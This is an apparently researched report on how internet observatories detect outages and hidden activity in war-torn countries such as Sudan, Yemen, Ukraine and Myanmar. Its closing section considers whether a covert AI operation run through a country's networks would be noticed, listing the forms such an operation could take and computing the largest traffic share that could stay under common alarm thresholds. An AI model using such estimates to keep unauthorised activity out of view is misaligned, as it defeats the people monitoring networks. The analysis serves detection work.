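APNIC's figure is the closest to a count of people, but someone who pays for an hour a week to receive a money transfer counts the same as someone who is online all day.

Access also depends on who controls the area. Geeska reports that smuggling networks, mostly under RSF control, bring terminals into Sudan through the United Arab Emirates and Chad, with other routes through Libya, South Sudan and Eritrea. A terminal sells for around $2,500, about five times the official price. In parts of Darfur the RSF charges owners $500 a year per device, although Global Voices reported a fee of about $100 for commercial use in the city of al-Genina in early 2024. The RSF has also used Starlink to guide drones, so some of the traffic labelled as Sudanese is military.

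Sudan's army-aligned authorities banned the terminals on 31 January 2024 and seized thousands. The army later offered free Starlink access in parts of Omdurman where people had no other connection. In Yemen, the Houthis ordered everyone in their territory to hand over Starlink devices by 1 May 2025. Starlink was still carrying traffic in Yemen at the time of the July failure, almost three months after that deadline, but the traffic is labelled only by country, so the data do not show how much of it came from Houthi territory.

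SpaceX can also end the service. It warned that it might cut off Sudan from 30 April 2024, and 94 humanitarian organisations appealed against the decision. The service continued, but if SpaceX had ended it, neither the RSF nor the army could have restored it.

### When the national curve recovers

Suppose a country's internet traffic is 100 before a war and falls to 30 when fighting destroys most of the local networks. Over the next two years, people bring in satellite terminals, which add 50. The local networks still carry only 30, but national traffic is now 80, so a reader who sees only the national curve would naturally conclude that engineers had repaired most of the damage. Many of the people who depended on the local networks may still be offline, since a small number of heavy users can produce the additional traffic.

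A change in the country labels Starlink gives its addresses can look like an overnight recovery. If Starlink relabels a busy block of addresses from Togo to Sudan, Sudan's traffic curve rises although nobody there has gained a connection. Comparing the date of a sudden, lasting step with saved copies of Starlink's list can show whether it coincided with a relabeling.

Satellite traffic also makes local outages look smaller. YemenNet's failure in January 2022 took Yemen's national curve close to zero. With Starlink carrying 60 per cent of traffic, shutting down every local network would lower the curve by only 40 per cent. Cloudflare's example thresholds are a 40 per cent drop if it is sustained and a 60 per cent drop for a single 15-minute block. If Starlink's share grew any further, every local network could fail without setting off a national alarm at those settings.

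Plotting each network separately avoids most of these errors. For Sudan, that means drawing separate curves for Sudatel, Zain and MTN, and leaving Starlink (AS14593) out of any claim about repairs, because its traffic may rise when people give up waiting for Zain's equipment to be fixed. A return of Zain's own traffic is evidence that its equipment is working again.

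## Finding where the data are missing

Outage data are thinnest for long blackouts, remote provinces and networks with few addresses. All three conditions occur in Sudan's western Darfur region and in the parts of Myanmar that have been offline for months or years. National graphs may look normal while people in these places have no connection. A reader can often spot such a gap by checking which period the baseline comes from, where the operator's gateways are and how many addresses the signal covers.

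### When a blackout becomes the baseline

Many outage detectors compare current connectivity with the recent past. Florian Holzbauer's netidee post *Internet outage signals* (2026) describes one for Ukraine that compares the number of /24 blocks responding with the previous week's average. This works well for an outage of a few hours, but in a longer one the blackout days enter the average and lower it.

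Suppose 100 blocks in a province normally respond and a blackout cuts the number to 40. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever the day's count is below 80 per cent of the average for the previous seven days.

| Day of the blackout | Blocks answering | Average of the previous seven days | Count as a share of the average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 91.4 | 44% | Yes |
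| 4 | 40 | 74.3 | 54% | Yes |
| 6 | 40 | 57.1 | 70% | Yes |
| 7 | 40 | 48.6 | 82% | No |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 100% | No |

The alarm stops on the seventh day, although nobody has reconnected. The detector can then also miss new cuts. If service returned for one day in the third week and failed again the next, the average would be only 48.6, too low for the second failure to trigger an alarm.

Cloudflare's software and Chocolatine avoid this by keeping outage values out of their forecasts. But in a war that lasts years, the old baseline goes out of date because people leave. In Kherson, according to Holzbauer's *Von Österreich zur Ukraine und zurück* (2025), about 13,000 addresses answered in March 2022, when some 330,000 people lived in the city, and 2,500 answered in February 2024, when about 50,000 were left. Connectivity had fallen 81 per cent from the 2022 baseline, but the number of answering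 addresses per 1,000 residents had risen from 39 to 50. Population estimates for a city under fire are rough, and if 70,000 people were left, the 2024 figure would be 36 per 1,000. Either way, most of the decline matches the loss of people, and the 2022 baseline would greatly exaggerate the damage to the network.

IODA's probing can also drift, but more slowly. Its method, Trinocular, uses about three years of past scans to decide which blocks it can judge. A block that stays silent for that long should eventually stop qualifying and drop out of the data, so IODA would no longer count it as down.

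The simplest check is to start the graph well before the blackout and read the absolute numbers. In Ford's *Ukrainian Internet Shrinks by Over 15%*, IODA's count of reachable blocks in the Chernihiv region drops from 270 before the invasion to 109 after it. A graph that began after the drop would show a steady line near 109. The starting date matters even more on Cloudflare Radar, which scales each curve to its highest point in the period shown. If a province had lost nine-tenths of its traffic before that period, its curve would still reach the top of the graph.

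### One gateway for many provinces

IODA publishes graphs for provinces, but these depend on a database that assigns internet addresses to places within a country. Suppose a mobile operator's gateway in Khartoum serves customers there and in Darfur, and the database lists all of its shared addresses under Khartoum. If the masts in Darfur lose power, the gateway still answers probes. The graph for Darfur barely changes, because it never included the operator's customers there.

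An operator's total traffic can fail to reveal a regional blackout. If Darfur normally supplies 8 per cent of the traffic, a complete blackout there lowers the total by 8 per cent, far below the 40 per cent drop that Cloudflare gives as an example of an alarm threshold. Aceto and colleagues describe the same problem in Iran, where address sharing makes it hard for IODA and Cloudflare to detect slowdowns or jamming in one part of the country.

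A recovery in traffic can mislead in the same way. When Sudatel's traffic began to return in February 2024, the operator-wide data could not show whether anyone in Darfur had reconnected.

Addresses also move, and Holzbauer (2026) found in *Turning Failure into Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, that they left Ukraine's front-line regions faster than other regions, so some of Chernihiv's missing blocks may be in use elsewhere. To limit this error, Holzbauer assigned a block to a region only if the geolocation data had consistently placed it there over a long period. In the Kherson region, 118 autonomous systems had at least some addresses, but only 34 had blocks that met this criterion. An outage at one of the other 84 could easily have happened in another part of the country.

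Before trusting a provincial graph, a reader can look up a local outage that nobody disputes, such as a power failure in the provincial capital. If the graph did not change that day, it probably would not show a shutdown there either.

### One address for every 190 people

YemenNet normally announces 870 /24 blocks, or 222,720 addresses. Yemen has about 41.8 million people, so there is roughly one address for every 190 people. Only about 18 per cent of Yemenis use the internet, but that is still about 34 users per address. Ukraine, whose population was similar before 2022, has about 10.5 million addresses, or 47 times as many.

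Yemen has so few IP addresses that probes from abroad mostly reach gateways, routers and servers, which can respond even when the customers behind them are offline.

Trinocular cannot track every block either. In 2012 it could track only 24 per cent of those with a route. If the same share applied to YemenNet, IODA's probing signal would come from about 209 blocks, or one for every 200,000 people. A town of 50,000 might not have a block of its own in that sample.

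AdenNet is smaller still, with 2,816 addresses in 11 blocks, so each block is 9 per cent of the network. netidee describes alarm thresholds that range from 5 per cent of blocks for a whole country to 20 per cent for a single network. The 20 per cent threshold is 175 blocks on YemenNet but only three on AdenNet, and one faulty router could take three blocks offline. The same percentage drop can therefore mean a minor fault in Aden and a national emergency in Sana'a. A graph that moves in a few large steps is probably based on very few blocks.

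### Documenting blackouts in Darfur and Myanmar

Most of the evidence that Darfur was offline in early 2024 came from people's accounts. The most useful is from Zain's managing director, who mentioned the RSF's demand that operators restore service in Darfur first. He blamed the RSF for the national blackout and had no obvious reason to support its complaint about Darfur, so his account is good evidence that service there was down. It does not establish when the outage began or who caused it.

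Access Now collected more than 120 testimonies and interviews about shutdowns in Gaza and Sudan between February and May 2024, according to Scoop's *Connectivity As A Weapon Of War*. The witnesses included doctors, students and journalists. People in Darfur also pay smugglers five times the official price for a Starlink terminal, which is indirect evidence that their phones don't work.

No public graph made abroad is detailed enough to show each of the 130 or more townships blacked out in Myanmar in late 2025. TechRadar's *The Sound of the Silenced* mentions an activist in the country who had to ride a motorbike to find a signal and call for help during an air strike. An account like this identifies one place without service and another with it. Enough such accounts from different travellers can map a blackout township by township, which route counts and traffic totals cannot.

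Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026) explains that Access Now checks each shutdown by hand with local media, United Nations contacts and regional partners. Access Now documented close to 2,000 shutdowns this way between 2016 and 2024. The method can detect a cut in one township, but it needs someone to get a message out. A shutdown in a district where every witness is dead, detained or unable to travel may never enter the database.

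In October 2026, Access Now published a study of internet shutdowns with no announced end, based on anonymous testimony from 2024 to 2026. It covers places including Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, an island belonging to Equatorial Guinea. It also discusses renewed restrictions in Tigray, the Ethiopian region where access was disrupted for more than two years during the civil war. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* reports the study's argument that people may still be unable to get online after a shutdown is officially declared over. Networks may be damaged, or service may be limited to some districts or hours.

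The end of a long blackout is harder to date than its beginning. A government may date it from the day it withdrew the order, an operator from the first working mast, and a resident from the first successful call. These dates can be months apart. Access Now's new dashboard of ongoing shutdowns helps because, unlike the annual totals, it keeps a case open across calendar years.

*Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) states that indefinite shutdowns increase every year. If this refers to the number in force, part of the increase could come from earlier shutdowns that have not ended. Suppose that six begin every year and two end. The number in force then grows by four a year, even though governments and armies are not imposing them more often. Separate counts of new and continuing shutdowns would show how much of the increase is accumulation.

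Testimony also lacks the precise timing that instruments normally provide. A witness may remember the month the network failed but not the hour, and outsiders cannot question an anonymous witness again. Dated records, such as the last message a phone received before the cut, would strengthen these accounts. If the messages on several phones from one township all stopped on the same evening, they would give a start date that no observatory recorded.

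### Durbin: watching traffic that arrives anyway

Firewalls often discard probes from abroad, but the networks behind them still send traffic out. *Durbin* (Enayet and Heidemann, 2024) proposes using this traffic to detect outages in single /24 blocks. It tests the idea with records from B-root, one of the 13 services at the top of the domain name system, and from a network telescope that the American organisation Merit operates.

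Durbin divides time into intervals of 5 or 25 minutes. For each address, it calculates the share of intervals in the previous two days in which traffic arrived. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the address is online, much as Trinocular does after each probe. Durbin classifies an address as offline when this probability falls below 0.6. For an address that normally sends traffic in 90 per cent of intervals, two silent intervals lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.16. An address active in only 60 per cent of intervals must be silent for three before Durbin classifies it as offline. Durbin counts a block as down only if even its most active address has fallen below 0.6.

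With B-root's records, Durbin covers about a million IPv4 blocks, 600,000 of them at five-minute precision. It also covers 15,000 blocks of IPv6 addresses, for which Enayet and Heidemann know of no earlier outage detection. About 5 per cent of all blocks had at least one outage too short for earlier systems to detect. Leaving out these short outages understates the total time offline by 15 per cent.

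To check Durbin's accuracy, Enayet and Heidemann compared a week of its results from January 2019 with Trinocular's for the roughly 880,000 blocks that both systems covered. They ignored disagreements shorter than one interval. Durbin detected 84 per cent of the outage time that Trinocular recorded. When it classified a block as online, it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but that is easy to achieve because Trinocular recorded these blocks as online 99.97 per cent of the time.

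The figures are worse when Durbin's reports are checked against Trinocular's. Durbin reported about 91 million seconds of outage across all blocks, and Trinocular confirmed only 13 million of them, or 14 per cent. Some of the rest may be real outages of five to ten minutes that fell between Trinocular's probes. But Enayet and Heidemann themselves blame false alarms on addresses that send little traffic, which are probably common in poor countries. An isolated report from Durbin would need support from another source.

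The gain in coverage is also modest so far. Trinocular covers about five million blocks, including most of Durbin's one million. With the telescope's data, Durbin covered about 63,600 blocks, but only about 3,600 were new. Enayet and Heidemann expect much better coverage from the logs of a large website such as Wikipedia.

Durbin would probably not have detected the blackout in Darfur, because queries to B-root come from resolvers, not phones. A customer in Darfur sends a query to the operator's resolver, which may be in Khartoum or Port Sudan and keeps sending queries for customers elsewhere. A website's logs would contain the Darfur customers' traffic, but under the gateway's shared address. Baseline drift is also a problem, since Durbin trains on only two days of data. Enayet and Heidemann acknowledge that any outage longer than the training period disappears, and that distinguishing a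 long outage from a change in use generally takes outside information.

### Scanning every address in Ukraine

Holzbauer's thesis includes a study, written with two colleagues and published in 2025, that extends coverage by testing every Ukrainian IPv4 address. Since 2 March 2022, the seventh day of the full-scale invasion, a server in a European data centre has sent each one a test packet every two hours. About 1.5 million of the 10.5 million addresses respond in a typical round. The study covers nearly three years, up to 24 February 2025.

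A full scan tests all 256 addresses in a block, so it can show whether the block is up even if only three have ever answered, whereas Trinocular needs 15. It can also detect partial outages. If the number of answering addresses in a block falls from 60 to 20, Trinocular still counts the block as up, even though two-thirds of the equipment has stopped responding.

The difference was clearest among small providers. According to Holzbauer, IODA listed no outages for Kherson's local providers, while the full scans recorded several that matched known events.

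| Event in the Kherson region | What the scans showed |
|---|---|
| Damage to the last working backbone cable, 30 April 2022 | Half of the answering addresses lost, 24 networks affected |
| Russian soldiers enter the office of the provider Status, 13 May 2022 | Fewer addresses answer at Status |
| Ukrainian forces retake the city, 11 November 2022 | Ten-day outage at Status, then a gradual return |
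| Destruction of the Kakhovka dam, 6 June 2023 | Disruption at three networks beyond the one already reported |

Status, a network operator in Kherson, confirmed that the seizure of its equipment had caused the outage in May. Kherson is a better test than most because an operator could check the result. For large networks, the scans also agreed well with Trinocular's results.

Disruptions were widespread across the country in the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25 and mostly confined to front-line regions at other times. Away from the front, they closely followed power cuts. The scans understate the disruption to households, because most of the addresses that answer belong to the providers' own equipment. Ukrainian providers must now be able to run their core equipment for ten days without grid power, so their routers may keep answering during a power cut even if home routers go offline within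 a minute.

Yemen would be easy to scan in the same way. At 8,000 packets a second, the Ukrainian scanner could test all of YemenNet's 222,720 addresses in 28 seconds. At the Ukrainian response rate, about 32,000 of them would respond, or one for every 1,300 people. Scanning would improve coverage of small networks and fixed lines, but even repeated scans cannot reach a phone behind a shared address.

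The method can miss outages of less than two hours, which can fall between scanning rounds. With a single scanning server, a fault near that server could look like an outage in Ukraine. Gateways can also send false replies, as Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found in Iran, where a full scan of the affected blocks would have recorded those replies as a dramatic recovery.

Detailed scans can put people at risk, too. In *Tracking Internet Disruptions in Ukraine*, Holzbauer, Strobl and Ullrich (2025) publish only totals for each block, not the records of individual addresses. They will reconsider this only after the war, together with Ukraine's national computer emergency team. Other researchers can ask for anonymised data, but they cannot fully repeat the analysis from the public data.

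### Breaks in the record

Some changes in a graph come from changes in the observatory's equipment. IODA switched to a different network telescope, ORION, after moving to the Georgia Institute of Technology in August 2021. A packet sent to a random IPv4 address has roughly a 1 in 8,600 chance of reaching one of ORION's 500,000 addresses. A telescope ten times as large would have ten times the chance of receiving it, so the same infected machines would appear in its counts more often. Figures from before and after a change of telescope are therefore not comparable, even if they appear on the same graph.

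The date of the move also matters when comparing recent outages with older research. Bischof and colleagues' statistics on how shutdowns differ from other outages end in August 2021, so they are based on data from the earlier version of IODA. Using them to judge an outage in 2026 assumes that the newer system would have recorded the older events in much the same way.

You can usually identify a break of this kind by checking the graphs of unrelated countries, because a war in Sudan does not change the telescope's counts for Brazil and Japan on the same afternoon.

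Long series also depend on funding. netidee supported Holzbauer's thesis with a stipend, and a doctoral project ends when the student graduates. IODA belongs to a university laboratory and OONI is a nonprofit. Both share their data for free, so they presumably rely on grants as well. If one of them stopped measuring for six months, nobody could collect the missing data later. A blackout that began in those months would have no recorded start, and the reduced connectivity could become the new baseline once measurements resumed.

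## Noticing activity that is new

Unlike a blackout, a hidden operation on a country's networks adds something, such as more traffic, a new route, or satellite dishes on a roof. Most of these additions don't trigger the main public alarms.

### Alarms for drops

IODA's developers write in their article for APNIC that they typically look for "a large, unexpected drop" in a signal. Chocolatine, the program that forecasts the telescope's count, discards unusually high values.

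Cloudflare Radar's traffic anomalies also cover only drops. When Cloudflare began publishing them in 2023, it said that they did not include unexpected spikes, and its *Glossary* still defines an anomaly as a drop. Cloudflare's guide for programmers, *Traffic Anomalies*, says that each published record gives the place or network, the times, the status and the data sources. The record has no field for direction, which is consistent with every anomaly being a drop. Cloudflare's *Release notes* (2026), which cover changes to Radar up to August 2026, list no alert for rises.

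*Traffic anomalies and notifications with Cloudflare Radar* (Belson) lists four kinds of Radar event that anyone with a free account can subscribe to: traffic anomalies, confirmed outages, route leaks and origin hijacks. Leaks and hijacks involve something new. In an origin hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to another network, as Campana Mythic did with Twitter's in 2021. Cloudflare detects this by checking whether the network announcing a prefix is the one it expects. An operator that announces its own newly acquired addresses would probably not trigger a leak or hijack alert.

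There are good reasons to concentrate on drops. Belson accepts that a rise can be newsworthy, for example when people go online to follow a major event, but considers sudden losses more urgent because governments use shutdowns to control communication. Drops are also easier to interpret. A fall to zero nearly always means that something has stopped working, while a rise has no upper limit and many more possible causes. Cloudflare describes upward spikes in Kenya's traffic as possible outliers, which some forecasting methods would have to remove.

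Cloudflare could not detect rises simply by reversing its alarm, because its forecast is the lower of the two middle values among the six best matches, which would exaggerate rises. If those two values are 98 and 104, an ordinary level of 108 is 10 per cent above the forecast but only 4 per cent above the higher value.

The software's forecasts also adjust to a lasting rise. Suppose a network's traffic doubles overnight from 100 to 200 and stays there. Since a rise does not count as an anomaly, the new values enter the history used for later forecasts. After about five days, most of the six best matches would be days at the new level, and the forecast would be 200. If the extra traffic then stopped, the level would be 50 per cent below the forecast, enough to meet Cloudflare's example threshold for a sustained drop and trigger the first alarm.

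The system does not cover networks with less than 1 per cent of a country's users. A hosting company may run thousands of servers, but it would probably fall below that limit because hardly anyone browses the web from them.

### Where something new could appear

Someone looking at the right graph may notice new activity even without an alarm. The table lists what could change in each kind of data, with an ordinary explanation to rule out for each.

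| Data | What could rise or appear | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Route collectors | A new AS, prefix or upstream | A new provider, such as AdenNet in 2018 |
| Probes and scans | More addresses that answer | Restored power, or false replies from a gateway |
| Network telescope | More source addresses from a country | A botnet, or a larger telescope |
| Cloudflare's web traffic | More requests, or a different mix of devices and bots | People returning, or people leaving |
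| Lookups at 1.1.1.1 | More queries, or newly popular names | Repeated attempts during a fault |
| APNIC's advertisements | A new provider, or a larger share for an old one | Blocked ads on rival networks |

Routing changes have become easier to see. In May 2026 Cloudflare added a chart that ranks the networks in each country by the address space they announce. According to Cloudflare, another chart has shown since August how much each upstream provider contributes to a network's paths over time. An analyst with a reason to look could use the two charts to spot a new provider in Yemen or a change of upstream in Aden within minutes.

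Cloudflare Radar has one list designed to show rises. Its "trending domains" are names gaining popularity at the 1.1.1.1 resolver, either in a sudden spike or steadily over a week. Cloudflare bases popularity on the estimated number of different users who visit a domain, so a single machine that looked up an obscure name a million times should hardly affect the list.

Cloudflare Radar also charts the share of traffic from bots, classifying requests with a bot score below 30 as probably automated. By default, the chart covers only requests for web pages. It leaves out calls to APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, though these could well make up most automated activity. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes newer charts that show the API share of traffic and split bots from humans by type of content.

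An activity's share of traffic can also rise when the activity itself has not grown. Suppose people in a country send 80 requests a minute and bots send 20. If a blackout cuts the human requests to 20, the bots' share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although they send no more requests than before. Something like this happened in Iran in early January 2026. Radar's public graphs show relative values, so a reader has to compare the share with the overall traffic curve before concluding that automated activity has grown.

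### Why rises are hard to read

Ohlsen reports that after Iran restored internet access in May 2026, traffic rose from 40 per cent of its pre-shutdown level on the second day to as high as 90 per cent. It rose only because people were coming back online. A repaired cable can have the same effect. In other countries that summer, traffic rose and fell with the schedule of World Cup matches.

Other increases have no agreed explanation. In a 2018 study of Yemen's networks, Recorded Future found that people there had submitted 164 software samples that year to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, compared with 13 from 2015 to 2017. The company suggested that AdenNet might have brought more people online or that attacks might have increased, but said the cause was unclear. About half of the samples were malicious, so the total did not show which explanation was right.

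A failure can also cause a rise, as a fault at DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain names, did on 5 May 2026. DENIC adds digital signatures to its records using a system called DNSSEC. Resolvers that support DNSSEC check each signature against a published key and reject the answer if the two do not match.

DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces the fault to a routine change of keys. The registry's software created a different pair of keys for each of the three hardware modules that sign the records, when it should have created one pair and loaded it into all three. It gave all three pairs the same identifier and published only one of the public keys, so about two-thirds of the signatures were invalid. DENIC had missed the error in testing because its test system had only one module.

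From about 19:30 UTC, resolvers that check signatures began returning errors for .de names, including many whose owners did not use DNSSEC. The number of .de queries reaching 1.1.1.1 rose at the same time. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that devices often retry a failed lookup three or more times. Ohlsen adds that resolvers normally answer many lookups from stored copies but cannot do the same with failures, so they had to repeat the work each time.

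If 100 people each look up one site and every device retries three times, the resolver receives 400 queries. A graph would show four times the demand while nobody can open the site. The errors also overstated the harm, because many came from the same people retrying the same names. 1.1.1.1 kept serving expired copies of .de records, which gave many users a working answer.

The response types showed that this rise came from a fault, since errors jumped just as the bad signatures appeared. However, a bug made 1.1.1.1 attach the message "No Reachable Authority" to its errors, which indicates a broken connection rather than a bad signature. Neuteboom and colleagues acknowledge that this hid the real cause.

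Three of DENIC's own monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures, but DENIC did not process their notifications correctly, so nobody intervened promptly. An alarm for new activity would also need staff to follow it up, and they would have more to check because it would produce more false alarms than an outage detector.

### The scam compounds on Myanmar's border

The best-documented hidden operations to become visible in this way are scam compounds in Myanmar, near the Thai border, where the use of satellite internet has grown. Criminal groups, most of them Chinese, run the compounds in collusion with local militias. The workers, some of them trafficked, trick people abroad into fake romances and investments. KK Park, near the town of Myawaddy, is one of the largest compounds.

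For years the scam compounds in Myanmar relied on Thai mobile signals, Thai electricity and cables across the border. In May 2024 Thailand's telecommunications regulator began checking that mobile towers near the border did not serve the other side. In February 2025 Thailand cut cross-border internet links to five areas with scam compounds, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability*. The compounds' operators increasingly switched to Starlink, which Myanmar does not permit.

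| Date | What became visible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Starlink dishes on the compounds | People looking across from Thailand |
| February 2025 | Dishes already common | An investigative report |
| Between February and late April 2025 | Starlink among Myanmar's providers | APNIC's estimates |
| April 2025 | 2,492 Starlink connections at eight sites | Mobile phone data |
| 26 June 2025 | Starlink the country's largest provider for the first time | APNIC's estimates |
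| Mid-October 2025 | Long rows of dishes at KK Park | AFP's drone footage |
| 22 October 2025 | More than 2,500 terminals disabled | SpaceX's announcement |
| 10 November 2025 | Starlink's share below 7 per cent | APNIC's estimates |

People on the Thai side of the border noticed the Starlink dishes first. In The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025), Michelle Moore of Global Alms, a charity in the border town of Mae Sot that helps victims of the compounds, says the dishes began to appear in 2023, after an earlier, short-lived attempt by Thailand to disrupt the gangs' connections. She was recalling this two years later, and the same article says Google Earth images show dishes in 2025 on roofs that had none the year before. Both can be true if there were only a few dishes at first, or if the earlier ones were on balconies.

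The count of 2,492 connections comes from International Justice Mission (IJM), an American organisation that combats human trafficking. IJM collected mobile phone data from advertising tools and network operators for eight large compounds. It already knew where these were, so it used the data to measure Starlink use at suspected sites, not to find them. Its analyst Eric Heinz warned the true number could be higher.

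IJM's figure was more than double that of April 2024. The Nation Thailand links the increase to Thailand's cuts, but the two counts are a year apart, and the period includes both the review of mobile towers and the severing of the cables, so the counts don't show how much of the growth followed either measure. Interviews cited by the Stimson Center are better evidence for a link, because they describe Starlink use expanding as the compounds lost their other connections.

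APNIC estimated that Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users reached as much as 14 per cent in the summer of 2025, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Starlink, utilised by Myanmar scam centres, sees usage fall nationwide* (2025). Another AFP report, Myanmar Now's *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*, says Starlink ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October. The reports differ on when Starlink first appeared in APNIC's data. Myanmar Now says it had too little traffic to register before February, whereas The Star puts its first listing two months before 26 June. On either account, it appeared more than a year after the first dishes that Moore describes.

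The compounds cannot account for most of this national share. A Thai police general said that as many as 100,000 people might still be working in them. If Myanmar has 20 million internet users, which is well under half its population, 100,000 workers all using Starlink would make up only 0.5 per cent of users. Workers who each handle several phones might load more of APNIC's ads, but they would have to load about 28 times as many as the average user to account for the 14 per cent.

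Civilians are a more likely source. The Stimson Center cites a finding by the Myanmar Internet Project that 80 of Myanmar's 330 cities have no conventional internet access. APNIC's estimate may also be too high, because the number of ads it recorded at two of the country's largest providers had dropped. Someone who saw only the national figure would have learned that satellite internet was spreading in a country at war, but nothing about Myawaddy or fraud.

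The fall in Starlink's share is just as hard to explain. It began at the end of September, before AFP published its investigation and about three weeks before SpaceX's announcement. SpaceX did not say when it had disabled the terminals, so it may have done so well before announcing it. But if Myanmar has 20 million internet users, a fall of seven percentage points is 1.4 million people, or 560 for each of the 2,500 disabled terminals. Either the estimates exaggerated the fall or many people outside the compounds also stopped using Starlink.

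The similarity between SpaceX's figure and IJM's is also no evidence that SpaceX had cut off everything IJM found, because the two counted different things. IJM counted connections in phone data at eight sites, and one terminal can serve many phones. Six months later, SpaceX counted terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Some reports said that terminals at KK Park and another compound, Deko Park, had stayed online.

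Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October and reported seizing 30 terminals, though independent analysts had documented thousands there. Satellite images gave a better idea of what was left. AFP's analysis found damage to around 100 buildings, but about three-quarters of the site appeared intact on 9 November.

Network records did lead investigators to some compounds. The Stimson Center writes that Thai investigations have occasionally identified surges in internet use and tied them to illegal cables running across the border to areas with compounds. An operator can see in its own records which lines are being used more and trace them to a building. SpaceX could also locate its terminals, as it showed by disabling those near suspected compounds, whereas outsiders saw only a country label.

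### Cryptocurrency miners in Yemen

Scanning can uncover a hidden operation more directly, by identifying the software a device runs. In its 2018 study, Recorded Future found 973 devices in Yemen running Coinhive, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Website owners usually put Coinhive's code in their pages, where it uses visitors' processors. All 973 devices were MikroTik routers on YemenNet (AS30873).

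Recorded Future's sources included Censys and Shodan, a similar scanning service that lets users search for particular equipment or software. The routers could turn up in such a search because they had public addresses and returned recognisable code. Recorded Future could also draw on an October 2018 report by the antivirus company Avast, which described criminal campaigns that used a known flaw in MikroTik routers to install Coinhive. Avast also listed the unusual ports, or numbered entry points, that the attackers left open.

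With those details, Recorded Future linked about 427 of the routers to campaigns that Avast had already described. It found no such link for the other 546, about a third of which were in Sana'a. Many of the routers shared Coinhive account keys, which suggests that a few people controlled most of them.

The study could not establish who those people were, but it offered three possibilities: another criminal campaign, an attempt by the Houthis' enemies to slow down YemenNet, or a Houthi scheme to raise money. Yet its opening summary says with "medium confidence" that the Houthis were using YemenNet to host the miners. Press coverage expressed even less doubt. Axios' *How Yemen's civil war went cyber* (2018) reported that the Houthis appeared to have installed the mining operations to fund their regime.

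The evidence fits ordinary crime at least as well. Criminals had demonstrably infected 44 per cent of the routers, using a widely available method that would have worked on the rest. The Houthis' control of YemenNet and the cluster in Sana'a add little, since an operator would be expected to have many routers in the capital. Identical routers at TeleYemen, which the Houthis also controlled, were not infected, and Recorded Future could not explain why. Payment records for the Coinhive accounts would have been much stronger evidence than the routers' location.

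An outage detector would not normally have registered the miners, because an infected router still announces its routes and answers probes, and mining can slow a connection without breaking it. Recorded Future noted that mining could overload some machines and knock them offline. IODA might then have recorded a small outage, but not its cause. The scans worked because Coinhive was a known program running on devices that anyone could reach. They would have missed a miner on a phone behind a shared address, and Recorded Future would not have known what to search for if nobody had described the program before.

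## Estimating whether an AI operation would stand out

There appears to be no public case of an internet observatory detecting a hidden AI operation, meaning sustained activity by an AI system that runs on a country's networks, or acts through them, without the authorities' knowledge. Whether one would stand out therefore has to be estimated. It depends mainly on how much traffic the operation would add and how much the country's traffic already varies from week to week.

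Such an operation could take at least four forms. First, AI agents in the country could call a model hosted abroad. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task step by step, for example by running commands or opening web pages. Second, somebody could copy a model into the country and run it there. Third, a site in the country could train a model jointly with sites elsewhere. Fourth, an AI system could scan or break into other computers through the country's IP addresses.

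### National traffic in Yemen and Sudan

Neither country seems to publish a current figure for its international traffic. The World Bank's *Pre-feasibility Study for International Broadband Redundancy Options for Yemen* puts Yemen's average at 4 kilobits per second per internet user in about 2022, or only 43 megabytes a day. With 26.7 per cent of 34 million people online, the national total was roughly 36 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

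The study also quotes a forecast by the research company TeleGeography that Yemen's demand would grow by 43 per cent a year until 2028. If demand has grown at that rate, the total in 2026 is about 152 Gbit/s. A lower estimate of about 30 Gbit/s assumes that use per person has not grown and that 17.7 per cent of today's 41.8 million people are online, the share that the digital policy website dig.watch gives for 2025.

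The 4 kilobits may refer to either traffic or capacity, which could differ by nearly a factor of two. Rwanda, for example, used 283 of its 487 Gbit/s of international capacity in December 2024, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps' *Rwanda’s International Bandwidth Increases By 48% During 2024*.

Sudan had about 14 million internet users in February 2024, according to Freedom House. At Yemen's rate of 4 kilobits per second each, they would need 56 Gbit/s. International bandwidth in Africa grew by 35 per cent a year between 2022 and 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). Four years of growth at that rate would bring Sudan to about 186 Gbit/s, though a country at war has probably grown more slowly. Tanzania, which is at peace, had 2,863 Gbit/s of capacity in use or ready for use in December 2025, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps.

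A figure of 100 Gbit/s lies within both ranges and keeps the arithmetic simple, because each Gbit/s is 1 per cent of national traffic. An operation's share would be about three times as large if Yemen's true total is 30 Gbit/s, and almost thirty times smaller if Sudan's is closer to Tanzania's.

### How large a rise would have to be

The observatories do not appear to publish figures for ordinary weekly variation either. For example, Cloudflare reported that traffic in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region fell nearly 50 per cent below the previous week's level in January 2026, but it did not report how much traffic there normally varies from week to week.

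Suppose that traffic at a given hour of the week has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, which means that about two-thirds of the values lie within 5 per cent of the usual level. A common rule treats a value as unusual if it is more than three standard deviations away. The smallest share of national traffic that would break this rule is:

smallest share = 3v ÷ (1 + 3v)

Here v is the standard deviation as a fraction of the usual level. The denominator is larger than 1 because the operation's own traffic is part of the new total. If v is 0.05, traffic must rise by 15 per cent, and the operation then supplies 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13 per cent, of the total. If v is 0.1, the smallest share is 23 per cent.

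Even this strict rule would produce false alarms. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about one hourly value in 740 is that high by chance. A single country would have a false alarm roughly once a month, and an observatory covering 200 countries would have about 45 a week.

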